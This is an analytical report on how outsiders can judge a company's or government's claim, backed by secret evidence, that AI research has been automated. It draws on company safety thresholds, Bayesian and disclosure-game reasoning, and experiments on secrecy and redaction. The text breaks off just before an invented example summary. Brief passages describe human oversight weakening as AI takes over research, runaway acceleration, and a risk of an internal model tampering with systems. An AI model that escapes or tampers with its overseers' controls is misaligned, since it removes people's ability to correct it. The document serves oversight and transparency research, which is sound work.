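# Declaring That AI Research Has Been Automated When the Evidence Is Secret

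## What would be declared, and why the evidence is secret

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the AI research and development work that human researchers and engineers did before. A model that writes the code for an experiment someone else designed is a modest case. Under full automation, models would choose the experiments, run them, interpret the results and decide what to build next. The leading AI companies already use their own models in their research. Several have also made automation a threshold in their safety policies, which is a capability level set in advance at which some rule or safeguard should take effect.

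*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) explains why people worry about automating AI research. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. As AI takes over more of the research, human oversight of it would probably weaken, and faster progress would leave everyone else less time to notice dangerous capabilities and respond. Participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, though most accepted that it is possible.

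A company or a government may one day announce that AI systems have crossed a threshold in the automation of AI research. In this report, a finding is the judgement that they have crossed it, a declaration is the public announcement of that finding, and the declarant is the company, agency or official that makes the announcement. Outsiders would want proof, but the declarant would often have a good reason, or at least a legal right, to withhold it.

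### One name, several findings

Toner and colleagues define automated AI research as any use of AI that speeds up progress in the field, and they deliberately don't distinguish sharply between AI that helps a researcher and AI that replaces one. This definition suits a workshop, but a declaration based on it would be close to useless because every leading company already uses AI this way.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows how far apart the more specific findings can lie. In the middle of 2026 it could have made at least four declarations about itself, all true by its own account:

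- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
- Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, by an estimate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.
- AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
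- AI had not replaced its research scientists and engineers, least of all the senior ones. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan quoted the company to that effect in 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026).

A headline writer could turn the code figure into "AI now does most of Anthropic's research" and the staffing statement into "AI has not automated Anthropic's research", even though both describe the same company in the same season.

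The gap between code and research has a simple arithmetical side. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of researchers' time, AI makes coding *s* times faster, and every result still needs coding and other work in the old proportions. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*).

If coding was half the job, a tenfold gain in coding speed makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and no gain in coding speed can quite double it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the model-testing nonprofit METR, discusses this case, in which the non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. Code output could then not more than double either. So when a company reports a much larger jump in code per engineer, either the bottleneck is less strict than assumed here or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code was. One reader of Kwa's post described something like the second possibility in product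 work, where the team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa offers the analysis as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree, and nobody knows the right value of *c*. The formula still shows that a share of code can't be read as a speed-up.

Research tasks also differ in kind. Toner and colleagues arrange them as a ladder, starting with software and hardware engineering, then conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks (standard tests with scores) for the top two rungs, and they warn that data on those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. The most dramatic declaration, that AI has taken over everything, would therefore have the shortest public track record to support it.

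### How companies word their thresholds

Company policies combine several of these meanings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined its "High" level of self-improvement as an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its "Critical" level was full automation, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one level for AI use that substantially speeds up progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

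One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The company has since changed the wording, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change as a move from simple statements to more specific detail. According to 新智元, one condition that can trigger the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

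On that basis, "significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast" means that the company found it was still under the line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, also reported that risk from automated research remained low and that the model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers. However, Anthropic was less confident in August than in its earlier reports. Its most specific tests no longer registered improvements, and it saw early signs of acceleration. METR, which saw a private version of the August report, agreed that the risk was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July.

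Rewording a threshold can by itself determine whether a model meets it. In the same report, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold, according to The Next Web, was AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. The new one is AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. There may be sound reasons for the change, but someone who knew only that the models had stayed below the threshold would have missed the most important fact, that the threshold had changed.

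### What goes into a figure like 26%

One of the most concrete findings on this subject is Anthropic's estimate that the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with humans still supervising. Anthropic used its own models as the raters.

The scale behind the estimate builds on *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a public work by the research group Epoch AI, named after the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI split the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI called the result a first attempt and invited corrections, and outsiders can read the list and dispute it.

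Turning ratings into a percentage requires further choices, each of which can change the result a lot. Suppose a company has sixty research tasks and AI leads sixteen of them. AI then leads 27% of the research by number of tasks, but only 10% by time if those sixteen tasks used to fill a tenth of the working week. The cut-off matters just as much. On a six-point scale, "led by AI" could begin at 3 or at 4, and the company could change its headline figure by moving the cut-off without any change in the work.

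The rater that judges whether a model led a piece of work is itself a model, and it may share the blind spots of the system it judges. It also relies on records that may show who typed something more reliably than who had the idea. If a newer model did the August ratings, some of the growth since February could come from the change of rater. An outside team could test most of this by having people re-rate a random sample of the same work records. But those records describe unreleased models and current research in detail, so a company would be especially reluctant to share them.

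The 26% figure also doesn't translate into a speed-up. If it were a share of staff time, and AI did that share instantly while the rest took as long as before, the formula above would give a factor of about 1.35. The factor would be higher if AI also helped with the remaining 74%, and lower once time spent supervising and correcting Claude was counted. The figure is therefore compatible with the company's statement that its research was not yet going twice as fast, but is weak evidence for that statement.

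### The evidence, and who can see it

The evidence for a finding comes from several places, and outsiders can see into them to very different degrees.

| Evidence | What it bears on | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Records of code and AI use | Share of code; share of tasks that AI leads | Totals the company chooses to publish |
| Staff surveys and interviews | How much faster researchers think they work | Summaries, if the company publishes any |
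| Tests of unreleased models | Whether AI can do research tasks | Only reported scores; anyone can test a model after release |
| Computing budgets | How much computing power goes to research, and who or what directs it | Rough totals from data centres; the division only if published |
| Speed of progress | Whether research is really going faster | Scores of released models; internal measures if published |
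| Hiring and staffing | Whether AI is standing in for engineers | Job advertisements and headcounts, often late |

The public scores at the bottom of the table let outsiders measure a speed-up in AI progress, but they don't show whether AI did any of the research behind it. Using only such scores, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a 90% acceleration in the best models' results to April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a heavier focus on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs.

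Testing released models also has limits. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found those abilities becoming harder to measure. The model doing the research may also be an unreleased one. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes "Model 2", a system that Anthropic used heavily inside the company and had no plans to release. According to 新智元, Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test built from real Anthropic research tasks, compared with 85% for the company's human researchers. Both scores bear directly on automation, but outsiders cannot check them.

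Some of the evidence would be weak even with full access. METR (2026) judged that the staff survey behind Anthropic's February finding gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

Toner and colleagues conclude that outsiders depend almost entirely on information that companies volunteer, and that this information is patchy. One reason they give is that many of the useful indicators take effort to collect, and companies have little incentive to make that effort. Existing data may also be commercially sensitive, and companies may choose what they share to support a story that attracts investment. Two recent transparency measures, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, do little about these particular indicators.

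AI companies have voluntarily disclosed some of this evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining loss trend, a record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Companies can compare loss over time, but it doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a falling curve looks the same whether people or models found the improvements.

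### Reasons for keeping it secret

Declarants have several reasons for secrecy, and it pays to separate them, because each one justifies withholding different things from different people.

The most obvious reason to keep the evidence secret is to protect trade secrets. How a company uses its models in its research is part of its lead over competitors, and it loses that lead if they copy the method. This is an argument for withholding the evidence from rivals, but a poor one for withholding it from a regulator or auditor who will never train a model.

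Theft is a separate worry, though it often concerns the same documents. A research insight that makes training much cheaper could help a hostile state or a careless developer, regardless of its effect on the owner's profits. Every additional reader, including the regulator, could leak it. When METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," an explanation equally consistent with commercial self-interest and public safety.

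Governments also keep evidence secret to protect sources and methods, meaning how they obtained their intelligence. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using intelligence collection to learn about automation inside foreign companies. Suppose an agency learned from an informant that a foreign laboratory's models ran 60% of its experiments. Publishing that figure, however harmless it looked, could expose the informant if only five people at the laboratory knew it.

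A good test can stop working once people know its contents. Toner and colleagues point out that realistic test environments are either proprietary or public, and that public ones may end up in the training data of the models being tested. A model that has seen the answers gets a score that means little. As tests become saturated, a company has fewer informative ones left and more reason to guard them. But this justifies keeping test questions secret much more than it justifies keeping scores secret, and only until the company retires the test.

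Finally, some evidence is secret only because it is embarrassing. It might show that a company missed its own warning signs or oversold its products to investors. Nobody gives embarrassment as the reason for secrecy, so they cite one of the other reasons instead. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classified information, forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. A company deciding what to leave out of a voluntary report faces no general rule of that kind.

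### Proprietary and classified evidence

Proprietary evidence is evidence a company holds and may lawfully keep secret. The company can later decide to publish it, and needs no one else's clearance unless a contract or law requires it. This is why Kaplan could answer OpenAI's loss curve with Anthropic's within weeks. The company can also show the evidence privately to anyone, usually under a confidentiality agreement. If a reader breaks that agreement, the company can sue, and deliberate theft of trade secrets can be a crime. Neither a lawsuit nor a prosecution makes the evidence secret again, and competitors keep what they have learned.

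A government restricts classified evidence by law to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. The official making the declaration may have no power to release it. In the United States, that power broadly belongs to the agency that classified the material and to those above it. If an ally supplied the intelligence, its consent normally matters too. An expert on AI research who lacks a clearance cannot get access just by signing a confidentiality agreement, as they might with a company's evidence. Anyone who leaks the evidence risks prison, and the government may lose its source as well as the document's secrecy.

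Company data does not automatically become classified when a company gives it to a government. Under the 2009 order, American officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A national declaration could easily rest on a mixture of company and government evidence, such as a domestic company's test results compared with intercepted messages from a foreign one. The company could then publish its test results while the government kept the comparison secret.

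### Secret criterion, secret evidence, secret finding

Whoever is responsible for declaring that AI research has been automated can keep secret the criterion (what counts as crossing the threshold), the evidence, or the finding itself. Each kind of secrecy leaves outsiders in a different position, though people tend not to distinguish between them.

Anthropic's August report is a typical case, in which the criterion and the finding are public but the company withholds much of the evidence. Outsiders know what the company claims and can ask what evidence would support the claim.

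A published criterion may still have a hidden part. Whether research has become "twice as fast" depends on the benchmarks and the period chosen for comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A company that published "doubling" as its criterion but kept its method of calculation private could meet or miss the criterion depending on the method it chose.

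When a test is classified, as the US government's benchmark for AI models is, the criterion can be secret as well as the evidence. If officials announced only that a model had passed, the public would not know what passing involved. A leaked score would not help much either without the test.

Evidence can also be public without a criterion for judging it, as with the OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on loss, and keep each one in force until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Until a company sets such a limit, readers can see the trend in the curves but have no threshold to compare it with.

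Outsiders may not know that a secret finding exists. Before mid-August 2026 anyone could read Anthropic's published thresholds, but the company had not told the public that Model 2 existed, so outsiders did not know to ask about any conclusion it had reached on that model. Toner and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which AI research accelerates enormously inside a company and the public sees few effects until the resulting systems start operating outside it. They propose whistleblower protections for that situation because most existing ones centre on illegal conduct and might not cover an employee who reported a secret but lawful acceleration.

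## When it is reasonable to believe a claim one cannot check

An outsider who cannot see the evidence behind a declaration still knows that the declarant chose to make it. The less likely the declarant would have been to make it if it were false, the more reason the outsider has to believe it. If a company would announce that AI had taken over its research whether or not it was true, the announcement should change nobody's mind, but if the company would almost never announce a false finding, its word could be nearly as good as the evidence.

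### How far a declaration should move belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the declaration = odds before × (chance of declaring if true ÷ chance of declaring if false).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has reached the threshold. Suppose also that the company would declare that it had with probability 0.8 if this were true and 0.3 if it were false. The 0.3 covers both lies and honest mistakes, such as a sincere announcement based on a bad test. The declaration multiplies the outsider's odds of 1 to 4 by 8/3 (0.8 divided by 0.3), giving odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. The claim is still more likely to be false than true, even though the company is more than twice as likely to make it if it is true.

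Now suppose a reviewer looks at the secret evidence, and endorses 90% of the true findings that the company declares and 20% of the false ones. An endorsement lifts belief to 75%. But if the company chooses what the reviewer sees, false findings will look better than they should. If the reviewer then endorses 60% of them, the same endorsement lifts belief only to 50%. Counting through 1,000 imaginary companies gives the same results:

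| What the outsider learns | Companies over the threshold | Companies under it | Belief that the company is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The company declares | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| It declares, and a reviewer who saw everything endorses | 144 | 48 | 75% |
| It declares, and a reviewer who saw selected evidence endorses | 144 | 144 | 50% |
| It declares, and a reviewer who saw everything declines to endorse | 16 | 192 | 8% |
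| The company does not declare | 40 | 560 | 7% |

All these inputs are invented, and in a real case people would argue about them, most of all about the rate of false declarations. If that rate were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the declaration alone would raise belief to 67%, but if it were 0.6, belief would reach only 25%. Two rational people can therefore react very differently to the same announcement because they disagree about how much to trust the declarant.

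The reviewer's 20% also needs care, because it is the rate at which the reviewer passes false findings that the company's own staff missed, and those are the hardest to catch. A reviewer who relies on the company's measurements may repeat the company's mistake.

Dudding recounts in the *Yale Law Journal* that the American government's public summary of its 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons left out every dissent and exaggerated the estimate's conclusions. The summary came out days before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. Anyone who judged the case from it was, probably without knowing it, in the same position as the reviewer with selected evidence.

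### What talk alone can convey

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker knows a fact and a listener acts on what the speaker says, but the speaker would like the listener to act as if the fact were somewhat different. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker can convey only a rough range for the fact, and that the range becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

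Suppose the true share of research led by AI could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely, and the company wants the public to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If the public took exact figures at face value, the company would add 10 points. The public would learn to subtract them, and the company would then add more. The most the company can credibly tell the public is whether the share is below or above 30%. The public guesses 15% if told it is below and 65% if told it is above. A company whose true share is exactly 30% would like the public to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one message to the other. Companies below 30% do better with the low message and companies above it with the high one, so neither group gains by lying.

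If the company wants to overstate by 25 points or more, even this arrangement fails and the public learns nothing from the announcement. Under the 10-point bias, if the company announced 26%, as Anthropic did for August, the public could conclude only that the true figure was below 30%.

In practice, a false declaration carries some risk. Investors may sue, employees who know the truth may talk, and the company's reputation may suffer. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, warns that a source loses credibility if the intelligence it publishes turns out to be inaccurate or exaggerated. However, the prospect of losing credibility deters only those who expect to be found out while they still care about being believed. Outsiders may never learn whether AI led a quarter of a company's research in a particular month. And a company that expects automation to decide the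 competition has less reason than most to worry about its credibility afterwards.

### What to make of silence

A company that has proof and won't show it is in a different position from one that can only assert its claim. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who could either prove the quality of their goods or say nothing, and concluded that buyers should assume the worst of a silent seller.

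Suppose companies have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, every company wants outsiders to think its score is high, and none can fake a result. If they all stay silent, outsiders guess 50 for each, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Once those have published, outsiders lower their guess for the silent ones to 25, so every company above 25 gains by publishing too. This process, which economists call "unravelling", continues until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

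Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if publishing has a drawback regardless of the score. If publishing gives away secrets worth as much to the company as 20 points of reputation, companies that score below 40 stay silent, and outsiders guess 20 for them. If the secrets are worth 50 points, no company publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from a company's silence.

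It also stops early if outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists. Ronald Dye made this point in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If each company has only an even chance of having run the test, those with poor scores can hide among those with no score. In the same example, every company scoring below about 41 stays silent, and the best guess about a silent company is also about 41, well above zero.

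A company or agency that cites secrecy as its reason for withholding evidence is relying on Verrecchia's exception, often fairly. But the harm from disclosure depends on who sees the evidence. Showing a training method to one reviewer under a confidentiality agreement harms a company much less than publishing it, so a company that refuses even this has a much weaker excuse, and outsiders should trust its finding correspondingly less. An agency's spokesperson deserves more leeway because they may have no power to release classified evidence.

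Dye's exception is harder to deal with because it protects declarants whom nobody has thought to ask. For example, nobody could hold Anthropic's silence about Model 2 against it until the company revealed that the system existed. Requiring companies to list what they measure, without the results, would remove much of this protection. By contrast, everyone knows that any laboratory training large models records its loss. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss trends, a third laboratory's refusal to publish its own is more informative than it was a year ago.

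An AI company's silence is also harder to interpret than the textbook seller's. Buyers know that a seller wants to look good, but an AI company faces some audiences that would welcome automation and others that would punish it. It might stay silent to hide a low figure from investors or a high one from a regulator.

### Reasons to declare falsely, and reasons to keep quiet

Money is the most obvious reason for a company to overstate how far it has automated its research. Investors may pay for the prospect of research that speeds itself up, and ambitious engineers want to work where that is happening. A declaration might also discourage rivals from competing or persuade them to negotiate. An agency also has reasons to exaggerate, since a finding that a foreign laboratory has automated its research would support a request for a larger budget, tighter export controls or emergency powers.

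Governments' public statements about who carried out a cyberattack are a close parallel, because they also often rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot see. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* notes that the decision to name a culprit depends on the political stakes and can be strategic or even deceitful. American officials told TIME that they declassify intelligence selectively because it works, first against Russia and later to counter China, Iran and Hamas. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said intelligence professionals make the final decision on each release. This protects sources, but it does not make the released items a fair sample of what the government knows.

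The motives for hiding a true finding are just as strong. Crossing a threshold may oblige a company to pay for new safeguards or hold back a product, and it may attract regulators. The news could frighten the public or the company's own staff. Competitors would also learn that the approach works, which is useful even without the details. A government might keep quiet to avoid starting a race, or because the announcement would reveal that it had a source inside a foreign laboratory.

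An outsider therefore has to consider the declarant's interests. A company that would suffer badly from declaring might declare a true finding only 30% of the time, but a false one only 2% of the time. Its declaration would raise an outsider's belief from 20% to 79%, compared with 40% for the more eager company in the first example. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, and reluctance can raise that ratio while making declarations rarer. The same company's silence would lower belief only to 15%.

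American courts use a similar idea. They generally exclude hearsay, but they admit some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing they were true.

According to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a sacrifice is informative if it would be greater for people who are faking than for people who are not. Suppose a company declares that its models now run its research and stops training new ones for three months. If it believes its own claim, the pause gives it time to bring a dangerous situation under control, whereas a bluffing company would only be delayed. The pause is therefore better evidence than the declaration, provided outsiders can confirm it happened.

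A statement that sounds like an admission can also be a boast. "Our system is so capable that it worries us" advertises the system, for example. Statements in the same report can also deserve different weights. Anthropic's finding that its research was not yet going twice as fast suited the company in one respect, since doubling could have triggered its threshold. Anthropic also admitted that its most specific tests had stopped registering improvements, and this deserves more credence because it was not in the company's interest to say so.

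### How people respond to secret evidence

People, including professionals, don't naturally reason according to Bayes' theorem. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts probability problems before and after a short lesson, and their answers followed the theorem more closely afterward. Members of the public, without such a lesson, seem to rely on cruder cues, including secrecy.

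*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people infer quality from secrecy. In the first, participants had both good and bad information about foreign political candidates. The researchers told some participants that the bad information was classified and the good information public, and told others the reverse. On a five-point scale for recommending a candidate, participants averaged 2.53 when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was.

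The second experiment, on 56 undergraduates, used two real American policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. They disagreed about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers randomly chose which paper to present as formerly classified, and most participants thought that one was more accurate and better reasoned, according to the researchers' account, which the security writer Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. The effect was small. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. She reports the difference as significant at the 5% level, although the p-value she gives, 0.24, looks like a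 typo for 0.024.

In the third experiment, participants again rated a National Security Council document more highly when they thought it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information. This experiment is the closest of the three to a declaration, because the public would also have to judge a conclusion that someone else drew.

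Later results are mixed. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Pedersen and Jansen found that a mixed group of intelligence students and professionals gave secret information more weight than open information, except on simpler problems. Mandel and colleagues found no such effect among professional analysts who saw ratings of the information's quality but not the information itself. The heuristic may therefore matter most for complicated questions, such as whether AI has automated a company's research.

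Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's article, argued that nobody should call greater trust in secret information a bias without showing that secret reports are less likely to be accurate than public ones. He has a point, because if classified reports are usually better, the label is evidence of quality, and participants in the experiment could not know that it had been assigned at random. But the argument is weaker for a declaration that AI research has been automated, because whoever makes the declaration controls the label. The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) points out that officials whose advice gains credibility from being secret have a reason to keep it secret. Once they classify material for that purpose, the label is no longer evidence of quality.

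Participants in these experiments could also read the documents, whereas the audience for a declaration usually can't, so the results apply more directly to leaked or newly declassified material. In July 2026 President Trump released a set of documents that he said showed weaknesses in American election systems. An international affairs professor writing in Columbia Gorge News (2026) warned readers against assuming that a record is true because it was once top secret. Such a record may be a draft, a fragment of a conversation or one source's unconfirmed claim.

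### When people can see that something is missing

A secrecy label makes the material people can read seem more credible. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that visible gaps have roughly the opposite effect. The study examined beliefs about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but a persistent conspiracy theory blames an American navy missile.

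In the first study, 2,524 people recruited online read a short article giving both accounts. One group then read three government documents supporting the official explanation. A second group read the same text with black boxes added over blank space, so that the documents looked redacted though nothing was missing. A control group read old recipes. Afterwards, 18% of those who read the clean documents leaned towards the conspiracy theory, against 24% of those who saw black boxes and 26% of the controls. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the black boxes removed most of the documents' effect. Both groups spent nearly five minutes reading the documents, so inattention does not explain the difference. The boxes did not have a stronger effect on people already prone to conspiracy theories.

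These readers were applying a rough version of Grossman and Milgrom's rule, that people who hide something have something to hide, without much regard for its exceptions. In a second study, the researchers added a note in which the government said the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. Conspiracy beliefs were again higher among those who saw black boxes, although this time both sets of documents reduced belief compared with the recipes. The note mentioned military operations, which may not have reassured readers wondering about a navy missile.

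*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment that varied the government's justification for negotiating in secret. Respondents disliked secrecy in general, but they were more willing to accept it when the talks involved sensitive information or when it made an agreement more likely, and less willing when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. People would probably be more willing to accept secrecy from an AI company that cites the danger of helping other developers than from one that seems to be avoiding embarrassment. But they would still have to believe that the stated reason was the real one.

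People may also forgive secrecy if they like what comes of it. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick varied whether the American government had kept its part in a foreign conflict secret while holding the circumstances and outcome constant. Across three experiments, she found the public cared more about outcomes than about secrecy. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that remarks from unnamed officials can raise support for military force, because people take them as a sign that the policy is succeeding. By the logic of costly signals, an anonymous remark should count for less than a signed one, since the speaker faces no consequences if it is false. But supporting a policy is not the same as believing a fact, so neither result applies directly to a declaration about AI.

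### Experts, parties and distrust

Research on cyberattacks comes closer to this case, because the public has to decide whether to accept a factual claim based on secret intelligence. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) tested how Americans respond when different sources vouch for a claim about who was responsible for an attack. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, and both gave far more weight to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies.

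The preference for independent experts is only partly right by the standard of the worked example. They have less reason to endorse a false claim, but they often see less of the evidence too, and a reviewer's endorsement means little without access to it. A declarant could exploit this by recruiting a respected outsider and showing them very little.

The public seems to care how certain the attribution of a cyberattack is. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) describes a choice experiment with 2,025 Americans to find how much certainty people need before they will support economic, diplomatic or military retaliation. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler, one of the researchers, says voters will not back retaliation for every attack. A declaration that AI research has been automated may therefore need stronger evidence if it would justify drastic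 measures than if it only informs.

Listeners also judge a source by whether they like its conclusion. Van Gerwen and colleagues gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch cybersecurity centre, attributing the recommendation in each to either a human expert or an AI. The students disagreed more often with recommendations they thought came from an AI, but they did not see the AI as more biased. They perceived bias when they disagreed with a recommendation, whoever had supposedly made it. A company that uses its own models to rate how much of its research AI leads may therefore find that people are more likely to reject the rating because an AI produced it. Complaints that a declarant is biased may also partly reflect dislike of the finding.

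Distrust alone should make a declaration useless but not counterproductive. Suppose someone gives a finding a 20% chance of being true and thinks the agency would declare it with probability 0.8 whether or not it was true. Their belief should stay at 20%. It should fall only if they think the agency is more likely to declare when the finding is false. If they put that probability at 0.95 and keep 0.8 for a true finding, the declaration lowers their belief to 17%. The experiments found little sign of such a reversal. Even in the first Flight 800 study, people who read redacted documents ended up with about the same beliefs as controls who read recipes, and were no more suspicious.

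Partisanship has a clearer effect on what people are willing to endorse. In another of Leal and Musgrave's experiments, Democrats appeared to answer strategically when a claim about an attack came with President Trump's proposal to retaliate. They seemed unwilling to support the proposal, whatever they thought of the claim. A declaration that AI research has been automated could meet the same response if it came with a contested bill or a request for new powers.

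Trust in the intelligence agencies can also withstand political pressure. Burns (2019) reported that most Americans, Republicans included, still had confidence in the agencies after two years of attacks from Trump, and that views of their effectiveness had improved slightly between 2017 and 2018. But the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that when the presidency changed hands between its 2020 and 2021 surveys, the share of Democrats who considered the agencies vital rose, while the share of Republicans fell significantly. People who disapproved of President Biden were also more likely to see the agencies as a threat to civil liberties. An agency's declaration might therefore persuade different people before and after an election, even if the finding and the evidence were the same.

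## Redacted summaries: what must be left in

A declarant that won't publish its evidence can publish a redacted summary, a public version of the secret document with passages removed or rewritten in general terms. Its value to readers depends partly on how the declarant made it. Suppose a company's internal report contains this sentence: "From March to June, Model K designed and ran 312 of the pretraining group's 520 experiments, according to scheduler logs." The company could handle it in four ways.

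| Method | What the public reads |
|---|---|
| Deletion | From March to June, ████ designed and ran ████ experiments, according to ████. |
| Generalisation | In the spring, AI ran more than half of the experiments in one of our research groups. |
| Substitution | [Passage removed to protect trade secrets. It gives the share of one group's experiments that AI ran, and supports the finding.] |
| Separate text | AI is taking on a growing share of our research. |

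Deletion shows readers where the gaps are and roughly how big, though what remains may be useless. Generalisation reads better but hides what was removed, so readers can't tell whether "more than half" stood for 51% or 95%, or whether the company picked the group where AI did best. Substitution removes the figure but tells readers what kind of evidence is missing and whether it supports the claim. A separate text is the riskiest method because readers have no original to compare it with, and its writers don't have to account for anything they leave out.

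Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in an American criminal case can let prosecutors give the defence a summary of a secret document instead of the document itself, provided the defendant has substantially the same ability to mount a defence as with the original. No judge reviews a declaration's summary, but the equivalent test would be whether it lets readers assess the finding about as well as the original would.

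A company making such a declaration also has a reason to rewrite its text so that no cuts show. The Flight 800 experiments by Nyhan and colleagues suggest that marking every cut may convince fewer people.

### What a reader needs

Someone who has to judge a finding without seeing the evidence needs at least the following:

- the criterion, including the baseline for any comparison
- the kinds of evidence, such as logs, test scores, interviews or intercepted messages
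- which way each kind points, and how strongly
- the strongest evidence against the finding
- any dissents, with some indication of what the dissenters know about the subject
- a mark wherever the declarant removed something, with the reason and, if possible, whether the missing passage supports the finding.

The criterion is usually the easiest of these to publish, and its details matter. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), either of two developments would cross the threshold for automated AI research. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could become twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as its best sustained pace without significant help from AI, with automation a plausible and substantial cause. "Twice as fast" means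 two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. The policy also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress.

A company that thought it had crossed a threshold like this might publish the following invented summary:

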